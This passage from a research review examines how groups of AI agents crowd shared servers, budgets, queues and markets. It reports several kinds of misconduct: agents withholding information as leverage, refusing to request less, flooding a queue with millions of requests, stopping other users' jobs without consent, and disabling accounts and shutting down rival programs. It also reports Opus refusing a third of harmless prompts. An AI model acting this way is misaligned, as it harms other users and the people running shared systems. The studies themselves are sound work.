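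A low overload rate can also mean that capacity goes unused. At a capacity of six, coin-flipping agents that each send with probability 6/7 overload the channel in 34% of rounds, while the opposed groups never do. Yet even if an overload blocks every message in that round, the coin-flipping agents deliver an average of 3.6 messages per round, slightly more than the groups' 3.5.

### Do more capable models choose more alike?

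Neither experiment shows directly that capability makes agents' choices more correlated. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, using seven language models in 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that a linear response to the gap between price and true value could explain, then measured how closely the remaining behaviour matched in each of the 21 pairs of models.

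Pairs of more capable models matched more closely. Average capability and whether the two models came from the same company together explained 47% to 58% of the variation in how closely pairs matched, depending on the measure of capability, but coming from the same company made no significant difference. The evidence is weaker than 21 independent pairs would provide, because each model appears in six of them. The remainder after removing the straight-line response can also include sensible reactions to trends or analysts' opinions, which capable models might share because they interpret the scenarios correctly.

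Such agreement can help in a market if the models are right about the true value. It harms agents that compete for capacity, even if each one reasons well, because no single choice is right for all of them. These agents need either different roles or independent random choices.

Language models are poor at making random choices. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six recent models to choose one option with a stated probability and the other otherwise. When the probabilities were unequal and the models could reason first, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always picked the likelier option, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. Three Claude Haiku agents that behaved this way at the bar would all stay home if told to go with probability 1/3. If told to go with probability 2/3, all three would go. They would overload a bar for two every time, whereas agents choosing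 randomly and independently would overload it in about 30% of rounds.

Reasoning worsened the tendency toward deterministic play. The open-weight model Nemotron 3.5 Lightning picked the less likely option 1,450 times in 3,840 replies when it answered at once, but only 46 times when it reasoned first. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which more capable models also played more deterministically.

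Models did not choose randomly even when shown their own past choices. When the target probability was one half, five of the six models Foster tested switched options in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. An agent that alternates goes half the time, as it should, but copies of it that start on the same option would always go together.

A random-number tool reduced the average error from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what chance alone would produce in samples of this size. The failure is therefore in carrying out a random choice unaided, and agents with such a tool could follow the C/N rule if someone told them the probability. However, they do not always choose to randomise when it would help. In a two-player game where predictable players do worse, Gemma 4 31B, another open-weight model, used the tool in only 7% of decisions when the payoffs were unequal.

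Thinking about how others will react can also synchronise agents. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of GPT-5.4-mini repeatedly chose between two identical roads. Independent coin tosses would give an average journey of 60.8 minutes. When a daily message named the less crowded road, the average was 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many drivers might switch to that road, about 96% of agents chose the other and the average rose to 95 minutes. Claude Haiku and Gemini models shifted in the same direction but did not converge on one road. When GPT-5.4-mini could reason before answering, the effect weakened and its agents no longer converged on one road.

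### Capability and coordination in other tasks

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) found no clear relation between capability and cooperation in a different kind of task, which suggests that capability doesn't generally damage coordination. Ten copies of a model had to complete tasks that required information held by other copies. They lost nothing by sharing it and were told to maximise the group's revenue. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as a perfectly cooperative program, o3-mini 50%, and the more capable o3 only 17%.

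Across eight models, the correlation between capability and performance was 0.16. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so this does not rule out a strong relation.

Yadav and colleagues also tested whether agents were unable to do the task or unwilling to help each other. o3 reached 95% of the perfect score when software answered every request for information, but 15% when software made all the requests and the agents only had to answer them. The model could do the work but withheld information, which its written reasoning often described as a bargaining chip. This failure differs from overload because sharing information does not use it up. A model that is good at its own task can still do badly in a group of its copies.

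*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for some newer models. Two copies of a model played a single round without communicating, and each was told that the other was the same model. The researchers scored the pair's total payoff on a scale where −1 is the worst possible outcome, 0 is the worst Nash equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy, and 1 is the best possible outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best outcome in five of seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four types and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three.

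Anti-coordination, in which both players gain by choosing different actions, is the closest of these games to competing for capacity. GPT-5.6 Luna was among the high scorers, but several open-weight models scored below −0.5 because their copies tended to choose the same action. Among the open-weight models, which had 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, larger ones did not consistently do better.

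Identical players in identical positions cannot reliably choose differently. If two copies of a model each independently choose the first of two actions with probability q, they differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which is never more than one half. GPT-5.6 Luna scored near 1, so something must have distinguished its copies, most likely that one was Player 1 and the other Player 2. The devices in Johnson's ward have no such numbers to use in dividing the channel.

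The advantage might also not extend to larger groups. In games with two teams and four to six agents in total, most open-weight models did worse than the equilibrium when the teams had to avoid crowding a resource. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B, scored about 0.5 with two actions to choose from but slightly below zero with three. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test Gemini 3.5 Flash or GPT-5.6 Luna in teams because of the cost.

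### How current the models are

The experiments that most directly measure overload used the oldest models.

| Experiment | Models tested | Agents per group | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson | GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, up to 410 million parameters | 7 (also 11 and 15) | Shared capacity |
| Mori and Johnson | GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 or 4 | Shared capacity |
| Yadav and colleagues | Eight models, including o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini | 10 | Free sharing of information |
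| Ezaki and colleagues | Mainly GPT-5.4-mini | 20 or 50 | Two roads |
| Sinishaw and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and 11 open-weight models | 2, or 4 to 6 in teams | One-round games |
| Foster | Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3 open-weight models | 1, or 2 in the game | Random choice |

Johnson argues that tiny models are realistic for devices that must work without a connection. That may be true of a cheap sensor, but the argument barely applies to agents running the models that companies offered in late 2026, which can read a capacity limit, write a program to draw a random number and follow an agreed schedule. Mori and Johnson's best models were about a year old by then, and GPT-4 Turbo was more than two and a half years old. Even Foster's three commercial models were not the most capable that their makers had released.

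Older results can still be valid. Foster's much newer models also had difficulty making random choices, and the limit on how often identical players can choose differently applies to models of any ability. But a measured overload rate of 72.5% applies only to the models and instructions tested. To isolate the effect of capability, researchers would need to test old and new models with the same instructions, the same number of agents and the same capacity, and record average demand and correlation separately.

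## AI agents on shared infrastructure

AI agents that share a server, a budget or a calendar can waste it for different reasons. Their interests may conflict, so each gains by taking more than its share. They may all make the same choice, even though some would gain by choosing differently. Or they may do their work badly and fail even their own users. Experiments from 2026 include all three cases, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

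In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, who had earlier tested AI drivers on two identical roads, studied agents that make similar choices. Each of 16 agents has one job to run on server A or B, and its only goal is to finish that job within four rounds. In each round it requests A, requests B or waits. If a server receives more requests than it can process, a lottery decides which succeed, and the losers can try again. Server A is out of service at first and recovers in the third round without an announcement. All the agents read the same capacity report, which is two rounds out of date.

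| Round | Real capacity of A | Capacity of A in the report | Capacity of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

The servers can process 20 jobs in total, enough for all 16, but only if agents request server A when the report lists its capacity as zero.

### Discovering the recovery

The researchers added 69 words to some agents' instructions, explaining that A might start out of service, could recover once and would then keep working. They did not tell the agents when A would recover or suggest trying it. In one version of the test, GPT-6 Luna agents missed 61% of deadlines without this description and 7% with it. A reminder of similar length that only repeated existing rules reduced missed deadlines to 52%.

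These agents could also see how many requests each server had received and accepted in the previous round. When Ezaki and colleagues hid those counts, agents with the description still missed fewer deadlines than agents with the reminder, by 29 percentage points for Luna and 36.5 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

To find out whether agents would try A without any sign that it was working, the researchers had a program send every job to B for two rounds and then let the 12 remaining agents choose. None of them tried A in 1,152 decisions without the description. When agents had the description, about 1% tried A if the report gave a single observation time for both servers. A longer report that gave each server its own observation time and labelled the figures as delayed raised this to 58% of Luna agents and 99% of Haiku agents. Luna's lower rate helped its groups, which completed 7.5 of a possible 8 jobs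 in that round. Haiku's groups completed 6.1 because nearly all their agents went to A and left B idle.

The shared counts could help or harm. In a version where A never failed, all 16 Luna agents chose A in the first round. The ten that lost the lottery all switched to B, which had been idle, and the eight that still had jobs after that all went back to A. Jobs waited 1.25 rounds on average, compared with 0.83 when the researchers hid the counts. Full use of both servers would have reduced the wait to 0.5 rounds. Mitzenmacher found the same herding among jobs that all join the shortest listed queue. During a failure, however, agents could learn from the counts that somebody had succeeded at A. In one such test, Haiku agents missed 20% of deadlines with the counts and 74% without them.

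### Nine jobs and eight places

A further test examined whether a record of one agent's success changes what the others do. A program controlled the first three rounds so that one agent had just succeeded at A and nine agents still had jobs. The researchers then showed the nine a record of that success or withheld it. Among agents with the recovery description, the record raised the share choosing A by 69 percentage points for Luna and 75 for Haiku. Missed deadlines fell from 34% to 14% for Luna and from 30% to 19% for Haiku. The record had much less effect when the capacity report was only one round old, because the report then showed that A had recovered.

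In the last round, A can process six jobs and B two, so one of the nine must fail. The table shows how many jobs get done and whether any agent could improve its chances by switching servers while the others don't.

| Requests to A | Requests to B | Jobs completed | Success rate at A | Success rate at B | Would switching help an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 6 | 67% | – | Yes, from A to B (100%) |
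| 8 | 1 | 7 | 75% | 100% | Yes, from A to B (100%) |
| 7 | 2 | 8 | 86% | 100% | No |
| 6 | 3 | 8 | 100% | 67% | Yes, from B to A (86%) |

With seven agents at A and two at B, an agent that moves from A to B lowers its chance of success from 86% to 67%, and one that moves from B to A lowers it from 100% to 75%. This split is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and no other fixed split is. The 24 Haiku groups that had the description and saw the record each sent all nine requests to A. That is not an equilibrium, because any one agent that switched to B would have been certain to succeed. Self-interest favored the efficient split here, but the agents missed it because they all reasoned the same way from the same information.

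Uncertainty about how many competitors were left does not seem to explain the agents' choices. At first, they knew only that 16 had started. When told that nine remained, Haiku agents still chose A in every decision. Luna agents chose A more often with one report layout and less often with the other, so their average did not change.

The breakdown of the loss also suggests that identical choices are the main cause. With assigned roles, the nine agents could complete eight jobs. If they all choose independently with the same probability, they can complete at most 7.40 on average, by choosing A 74% of the time. In the equilibrium where they all use the same probability, they choose A 81% of the time and complete 7.29. The lack of roles reduces output by 0.6 of a job, self-interest by another 0.1, and sending everyone to A by a further 1.3.

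### The same number or different numbers

Ezaki and colleagues repeated the last round with five models and 24 groups per condition. They also added a random number between 0 and 1 to some prompts, without explaining its purpose. Either all nine agents in a group got the same number or each got a different one. These two conditions used the same set of prompts and differed only in how the researchers grouped them. The table gives the average number of jobs completed.

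| Model | Success withheld | Success shared | Shared, plus the same number for all | Shared, plus different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.29 | 6.04 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.75 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.12 | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.21 | 6.00 | not tested | 5.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.88 | 4.88 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

After seeing the success, the GPT and Claude agents sent nearly every request to A. Sol and Opus did so even though they could reason at some length first. Gemini made the opposite mistake, sending 68% of its requests to the smaller server.

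Sharing the success clearly helped only Sol in this test. Luna and Haiku gained little because about half of their agents chose A without the record. In an earlier run with the same prompts, only about a quarter did. The researchers warn that such rates are not fixed properties of a model, so the pattern of crowding deserves more trust than any single percentage.

Sol's results show the effect of choices that move together separately from the effect of a wrong average. When all agents in a group had the same number, 74% of all requests went to A, which is the best possible average for independent choices. But 17 of the 24 groups sent every request to A, and the other seven sent most of theirs to B. When the numbers differed within each group, 73% of requests went to A and the groups completed 2.1 more jobs on average. Since total demand for each server hardly changed, almost all of that gain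 came from agents' choices no longer moving together. Without any number, the average was wrong because every group sent nine requests to A, so demand there never varied and was always too high.

Sol used the number to decide whether to choose B, although nobody told it to. In a similar test, its agents never chose B in 150 decisions with numbers below 0.7, and chose it in 44 of 66 decisions with higher numbers. Haiku ignored the number. Opus was tested separately and only with different numbers, and it refused to answer a third of the prompts that contained one. Each refusal counted as waiting, which helps explain why its groups completed fewer jobs than they did without a number.

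An explicit rule helped some models that didn't use the number on their own. When the researchers told agents with numbers below 0.22 to choose B and let the rest choose freely, Haiku's groups rose from 6.00 to 7.33 jobs. Luna's fell from 6.25 to 5.25 because too many of the remaining agents also chose B. With a rule that fixed every agent's choice, Sol's and Haiku's groups completed 7.46 jobs. They fell short of eight because the number of agents who draw below 0.22 varies from group to group.

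Identical choices do not always waste capacity. If n jobs remain for h rounds and the servers can process a and b jobs per round, sending every request to A loses

min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha)

jobs. For nine jobs, one round and capacities of six and two, the loss is two. It is zero if only six jobs remain or if there is a second round, and Haiku and Luna lost nothing in either case. When the researchers cut A's capacity to three, sharing the success made Luna's groups worse off. The share of agents choosing A rose from 36% to 91%, and completed jobs fell from 4.71 to 3.75.

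### When each agent gains by asking for more

On other shared systems, no agent gains by acting differently from the others. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* describes a "race for compute" among five AI agents that produce images, text, video, code and speech on one server. The server can supply 20 units of computing power per round, and each agent requests between 2 and 8. When the total requested, R, exceeds 20, the server multiplies each request by (20/R)². The researchers call this factor the System Reduction Ratio and use it to measure efficiency. It equals 1 when there is no overload.

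If all five agents ask for 4 units, they all get 4. If one of them asks for 8 instead, R rises to 24 and the ratio falls to 0.69, so that agent gets 5.6 units and each of the others gets 2.8. If all five ask for 8, the ratio falls to 0.25 and each gets 2. Under overload, an agent gets more by asking for more as long as its request is smaller than the others' combined, and the limits on requests guarantee that it is. An agent that cares only about its own work should therefore ask for 8 whatever the others do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like technical trading in the simulated stock market.

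The ratio overstates the waste because it measures how much of each request the server grants. The share of capacity that reaches the agents is 20/R, the square root of the ratio. When all five agents ask for 8, the server grants a quarter of each request but delivers half its capacity.

In different conditions, the researchers told agents to put their own quality first, to put avoiding overload first, or to pursue both goals without ranking them. Efficiency was lowest when agents put their own quality first, but overload persisted under all three instructions, even though agents got a report on the cuts after each round. Some agents refused to ask for less and counted on the others to do so. The researchers ran each condition only three times, for five rounds each time, which is enough to show that overload persists but not to measure small differences between instructions.

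Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests. These figures show how much traffic the agents wasted, but not how many jobs they lost, which depends on how many the system could have accepted.

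An agent can get more places by polling faster if each free place goes to the next agent to ask. Suppose ten agents each ask once a second and each get a tenth of the places. An agent that starts asking 30 times a second makes 30 of every 39 requests and gets about 77% of the places. If the others do the same, each agent is back to a tenth, and the system has to handle 30 times as much traffic.

Anthropic presents the queue as an example of a broader tendency for agents built on the same model to act alike. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them named their copy of the code "mvp-game-loop". Several agents asked to write a short story on any subject chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a group told to build something impressive, more than half the agents built one of two kinds of program, although they could talk to each other. Anthropic expects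 more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and run on different models, but still much less than among people in the same situation.

The agents' similarity probably made the surge in requests more sudden, since they all arrived at the same strategy. But agents built on different models would also have a reason to poll faster than their rivals. Variety among agents could fix the crowding at server A, where an agent gains by choosing differently from the others. Agents in the queue or competing for compute need a limit or an agreement that removes the benefit of asking for more.

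### One agent each or one agent for everybody

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) examines what happens when several people with different goals each send their own agent to a shared resource. The researchers built 77 scenarios in four environments and tested up to five models in each, including Claude Opus 5, two versions of GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-max. The models could handle each request on its own. The researchers compared a single coordinator that served everyone with a team in which each person had an agent and the agents could message one another.

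| Shared resource | Measure | Opus 5: coordinator, team | Sonnet 5: coordinator, team | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for computing jobs | Share of the best possible value | 64%, 30% | 32%, 12% | A leader told to rank jobs by value |
| Queue for adding code before a release | Share of the best possible value | 92%, 81% | 93%, 78% | Knowing the order of priority and which change to drop |
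| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84%, 71% | 74%, 65% | Firm instructions on booking |
| Group order or booking | One person's request honored | Coordinator about twice as often | Coordinator about twice as often | No checkout with unread messages |

The budget was too small for everyone's jobs, and many agents did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents acted at least once, compared with only 10% and 25% in teams of 16. Greed can't explain this, because an agent that never submits a job gets nothing for its own user.

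GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. But runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The interference harmed the users whose jobs were affected, but the group seems to have lost more from having nobody set priorities. A leader with no jobs of its own could set them. Claude teams with a leader told to rank jobs by value beat the coordinator when there were four or eight users, but not when there were 16.

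When the clinic's Opus 5 agents missed an urgent patient whose details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of cases. Opus agents typically booked such patients for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Stopping the agents from messaging each other, while leaving them the clinic's shared notes, raised Opus 5's success rate from about 70% to 81%. The most effective instructions told agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers such as relatives, and book before ending the call. These instructions raised the teams' success rates to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, well above those of coordinators without them.

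Late information caused problems in the group orders. In 94% to 99% of completed orders, the agent that checked out had been sent the special request, but it had read the message in only 47% to 67% of them. Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that had failed. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed orders and 62% of Sonnet 5's, compared with 46% and 30% for rerunning them without the block. Letting only a leader check out worked no better than rerunning the orders, although a leader had helped with the budget.

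Comparing a team of agents with a single coordinator can't show why the team does worse, because a coordinator removes conflicts between agents, duplicated choices and missed messages all at once. The remedies give better evidence of the cause. At the clinic and in the group orders, better procedures recovered much of the loss without changing what people wanted, so poor execution was a large part of the problem. In the code queue, agents did much better once they knew which changes mattered most.

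The researchers are releasing 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench. Running each one once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which puts repeated tests beyond most academic budgets. The main scores come directly from records of the agents' actions, but the counts of interference without consent rely on an AI judge whose decisions the researchers did not check against human judgments.

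More capable models may avoid some of these execution failures. When Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents write a game together, the two oldest models proposed hundreds of changes that conflicted and never became part of the shared program. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 did well while working on files that other agents had also written.

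### Evidence from systems in use

All of these losses occurred in simulated services, but the conditions for them already exist in real ones. *R³-Bench* (2026), a test of how models divide limited computing among problems, cites a finding that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage at least three agents at once in a given week. These agents draw on limited quotas and computing capacity, although one person's agents do not have to serve rival users. In a blog post on the team experiments, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) point to products that bring different people's agents together. DoorDash lets several people's agents add food to one group order, and Slack and OpenAI offer shared workspaces for agents and teammates.

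Much less is known about how often agents in these systems interfere with each other. Anthropic calls true multiagent systems "still in their infancy", but says that behavior it saw in real use inspired one of its tests. In that test, three agents on a shared machine each had to rewrite the same program in a different language. They did not know about each other at first, mistook each other's changes for sabotage, and began to disable accounts and shut down rival programs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. The conflict began with the people who gave the agents incompatible orders.

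Paliskara and colleagues also cite two real incidents from 2026, one at the AI company Hugging Face and one in which a group of agents took over a public wiki. They note that the agents in each incident shared a goal, so neither is evidence of rival users' agents exhausting a resource. The closest precedent for overload is in ordinary software, where programs that lose their connection to a server at the same moment tend to try to reconnect at the same moment. Engineers already make such programs wait a random length of time before retrying.

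## AI agents in shared markets

A market outcome that hurts some people often benefits others. Suppose five firms sell the same product to a total of 30 customers a day, one unit each. If competition lowers the price from $2.00 to $1.50, the firms together lose $15 a day and the customers gain $15. If the firms then collude to restore the old price, they regain the $15 at the customers' expense. As long as customers buy the same amount, neither change alters the total benefit to firms and customers. That total falls if a price war closes firms that customers would have needed later, or if high prices stop people from buying things they value at more than the cost of making them. Anyone who claims that AI agents damage a market therefore has to say whether they are counting the effects on sellers, buyers or both.

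### Price wars among AI firms

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates a market in which language models run five competing firms for up to 365 days. Each firm starts with $500, and each day works as follows.

1. Every firm sees some of its competitors' latest prices and its own recent results. It then sets a price and buys stock at $1 a unit.
2. About 30 customers arrive. Each compares one, three or five firms at random and buys one unit from the cheapest.
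3. Every firm pays $2 in overheads and a 5% tax on its cash. A firm whose cash falls below zero closes for good.

The more firms customers compare, the more a firm gains by undercutting the others. Suppose all five firms charge $2, so each sells six units and makes $4 a day before tax. The table shows what the rules imply if one firm cuts its price to $1.90.

| Firms each customer compares | Units sold by the cheaper firm | Its daily profit | Daily profit of each other firm |
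|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | $3.40 | $4.00 |
| 3 | 18 | $14.20 | $1.00 |
| 5 | 30 | $25.00 | −$2.00 |

If the others match the cut, each firm sells six units again but earns less on them. At six sales a day, a firm must charge at least $1.33 per unit to cover its overheads. If it charges only the unit cost, overheads and tax use up its money in about 51 days.

Karten and colleagues ran this market three times with each of three models. These are the results when customers compared three firms.

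| Model | Firms that went bankrupt | Final average price |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | $3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | $3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | $1.94 |

The Gemini firms undercut each other until they were selling below cost and most had closed. A surviving firm then raised its price. Of the 15 firms, 13 (87%) failed, so at least one of the three runs ended with no sellers. Customers benefited from the price war while it lasted, but afterwards paid 76% more than the Sonnet firms' customers.

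Selling below cost loses money on every sale, so it is not a best response to the day's prices. It can be profitable only if the firm outlasts its competitors and then charges more. The published results do not show whether the models planned this or simply cut prices in response to each other's cuts.

The researchers then told some firms to act as "stabilizing firms", which never sell below their costs and ignore competitors' price cuts. When customers saw only one firm each, having three stabilizing firms out of five kept the bankruptcy rate between 13% and 20%. When customers compared three firms, more than 80% of the Gemini and GPT firms still went bankrupt with three stabilizing firms. The rate for Gemini fell to 7% when all five were stabilizing firms.

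When customers compared all five firms, more than 65% of firms failed with every model, even if all five were stabilizing firms. Karten and colleagues attribute this to stronger undercutting, but the market's rules could cause these failures even if no firm sold below cost. A firm that is one cent cheaper than the rest gets every customer, while the other four pay overheads with no revenue. Real products differ in more than price, so a real firm would rarely lose all its customers over a one-cent difference.

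### What training for stability achieved

Karten and colleagues also trained a small open-weight model, Qwen 3.5 9B, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The trained firms competed against copies of the original model. As more firms survived, the researchers reduced the number of stabilizing firms to make the task harder. During training, the survival rate rose from 21% to 87% and the price settled near $2. The trained firms also protected their competitors, whose survival rate rose from 0% to 68%. These markets lasted only 32 days, and the competitors did not adapt to the trained firms.

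The researchers compared 20 models using an Economic Alignment Score, which averages four measures: stability, honesty, survival and profit. Stability is (1 − bankruptcy rate) × (1 − price volatility), with volatility scaled from 0 to 1. The researchers measured honesty in a second simulated market, where one seller uses several false identities to pass off poor used cars as good ones. The trained model scored 0.79, up from 0.47 and higher than any other model. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60 and GPT 5.4 scored 0.38. Size did not predict the score. Two versions of Hermes with 405 billion parameters scored 0.72 and 0.18, while a Llama model with 3 billion scored 0.28.

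The score favors sellers because none of its four parts measures the price that customers pay. Five firms that agreed to charge a steady $4 would score very well on stability, survival and profit. Even the trained firms' price of $2 is 50% above the $1.33 that would cover their overheads. An instruction not to follow competitors' price cuts can prevent a collapse, but it would also help a cartel.

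### The Flash Crash

Karten and colleagues compare their price war to the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, but that crash worked differently. According to the official report, as summarised in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, an investor used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on an American share index. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them back and forth with each other. In one 14-second period, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the report's figures quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

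Their trades increased volume, so the program sold faster. If each contract it sold led to more than 11 trades within a minute, its sales would grow even without any other trading, because 9% of 11 is about one. CNNMoney (2010) reports that the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, which briefly erased $1 trillion in market value. The futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Its owner, CME Group (2010), says the pause gave traders time to enter new orders, after which prices recovered.

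The risk was endogenous because the program's rule responded to volume that its own sales had helped create. But the program was not the only cause. Chilton (2010), a commissioner at one of the regulators, says in the statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the market all day, and buyers were already scarce when the program started.

### Runs and congestion

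A mutual fund can suffer a run if investors redeem their shares because they expect others to do so. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper from the European Central Bank, tested how AI investors behave in such a fund. It has 50 investors with one share each. Thirty of them choose whether to redeem now or stay, and the other 20 always stay. Anyone who redeems gets 1, but the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay them. If W investors redeem, each one who stays gets

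2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the fund's investments. The table shows the payoffs when θ is 0.6.

| Other investors who redeem | Payoff from redeeming | Payoff from staying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 29 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

Redeeming is always better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is always better when it is above 0.76 (rounded up to 0.77 in the paper). Between these values there are two Nash equilibria, one where all 30 stay and one where all 30 redeem. At θ = 0.6, each redemption lowers the fund's total payout by 0.5. If all 30 redeem, the total falls from 60 to 45, and the 20 investors who always stay get 0.75 each instead of 1.20.

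Each device that transmits on the hospital ward's channel makes transmitting less attractive to the others, whereas each redemption from the fund makes redeeming more attractive to the other investors. If all seven devices followed one shared coin toss, they would all lose every round. If all 30 investors followed one, each would be playing a best response whichever way it landed. The danger in a fund is therefore that investors all settle on redeeming, rather than that they act alike. Independent coin tosses are a useful baseline under congestion, but they would cost the fund an average of 7.5 compared with everyone staying.

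### Two kinds of AI investor

Anand and colleagues first tested investors that use Q-learning, a trial-and-error learning method. Each investor estimates the payoffs from redeeming and staying at each level of θ and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. After each round, it updates its estimate for the action it took to 90% of the old estimate plus 10% of the latest payoff. Training lasted 500,000 rounds, and the investors experimented less as it went on.

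These investors all redeemed when θ was below about 0.558 and all stayed when it was above. At that value, redeeming and staying have the same average payoff for an investor if each of the other 29 chooses by tossing a fair coin.

The researchers then added default risk by making the fund's investments double in value with probability θ and otherwise become worthless, which left the average return unchanged. In theory, investors who care only about average payoffs should behave as before, but the Q-learning investors came to redeem at almost every level of θ, even where staying was better regardless of what the others did.

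Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Suppose θ is 0.8, everyone stays, and an investor correctly estimates the payoff from staying at 1.6. Five defaults in a row would cut that estimate to 0.94. Because redeeming always pays 1, the investor would then switch to redeeming and rarely try staying again. The chance of default in any given five rounds in a row is 1 in 3,125, but an investor encounters each level of θ thousands of times during training. A default also affects everyone who stayed, so their estimates fall together, and each investor who switches lowers the payoff for those who still stay.

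The size of this bias should depend on how fast the investors learn. If they gave the latest payoff a weight of 1% instead of 10%, it would take 47 defaults in a row to have the same effect. So the result is a warning about particular settings as well as Q-learning.

The second kind of investor was a language model, DeepSeek's R1-0528. Thirty copies each made one decision without any training in the game. They all redeemed when θ was below 0.5, and all stayed when it was high enough to make staying the better choice regardless of what the others did. Between these two limits, some copies redeemed and others stayed, despite having the same instructions. Default risk hardly affected them because they calculated average payoffs.

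Anand and colleagues used another language model to analyse the copies' written reasoning. At θ = 0.55, copies stayed if they expected everyone to choose the best joint outcome. They redeemed if they expected others to play safe, thought both choices equally likely, or focused on the worst case. The researchers think tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to switch the model from one sensible line of reasoning to another. In the server experiments, by contrast, copies of a model often all chose the same server. Copies with the same instructions can therefore make the same choice or different ones.

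Giving each copy slightly different information made their reasoning more alike. When each saw only a private estimate of θ with an error of up to 0.05, they all reasoned that investors would redeem if their estimate fell below some threshold. The theoretical threshold is 0.572. Total redemptions followed the theory closely overall, although in one round at θ = 0.55, 16 of the 30 copies redeemed, while the predicted average was about 22.

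Kazinnik told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) that this sensitivity to the type of AI is "a new form of model risk". But the experiment covers only one language model, and others might predict investors' behavior differently.

### Traders that react alike

Ross and colleagues, who found that more capable models trade more alike, also studied what such similarity does to a market. If the part of each trader's orders that mispricing does not explain has variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between traders, the variance of its average across N traders is

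(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

This is Mori and Johnson's formula for correlated agents, applied to an average instead of a total. The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second does not. For the seven models Ross and colleagues tested, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. The average across a hundred such traders would have a variance of about 0.010, compared with 0.0002 if they were independent.

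Whether this matters depends on what the traders know. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which an asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120 and then fell to 90. They gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. The AI traders received a noisy estimate of the true value, and the more of them there were, the closer the price stayed to that value. In markets with only AI traders, the average gap was 1.33 for Gemini, 1.69 for Haiku and 2.10 for Sonnet. Gemini's gap was smallest because it traded most strongly whenever the price differed from the true value. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* that language models generally kept an asset's price near its true value in a standard trading experiment.

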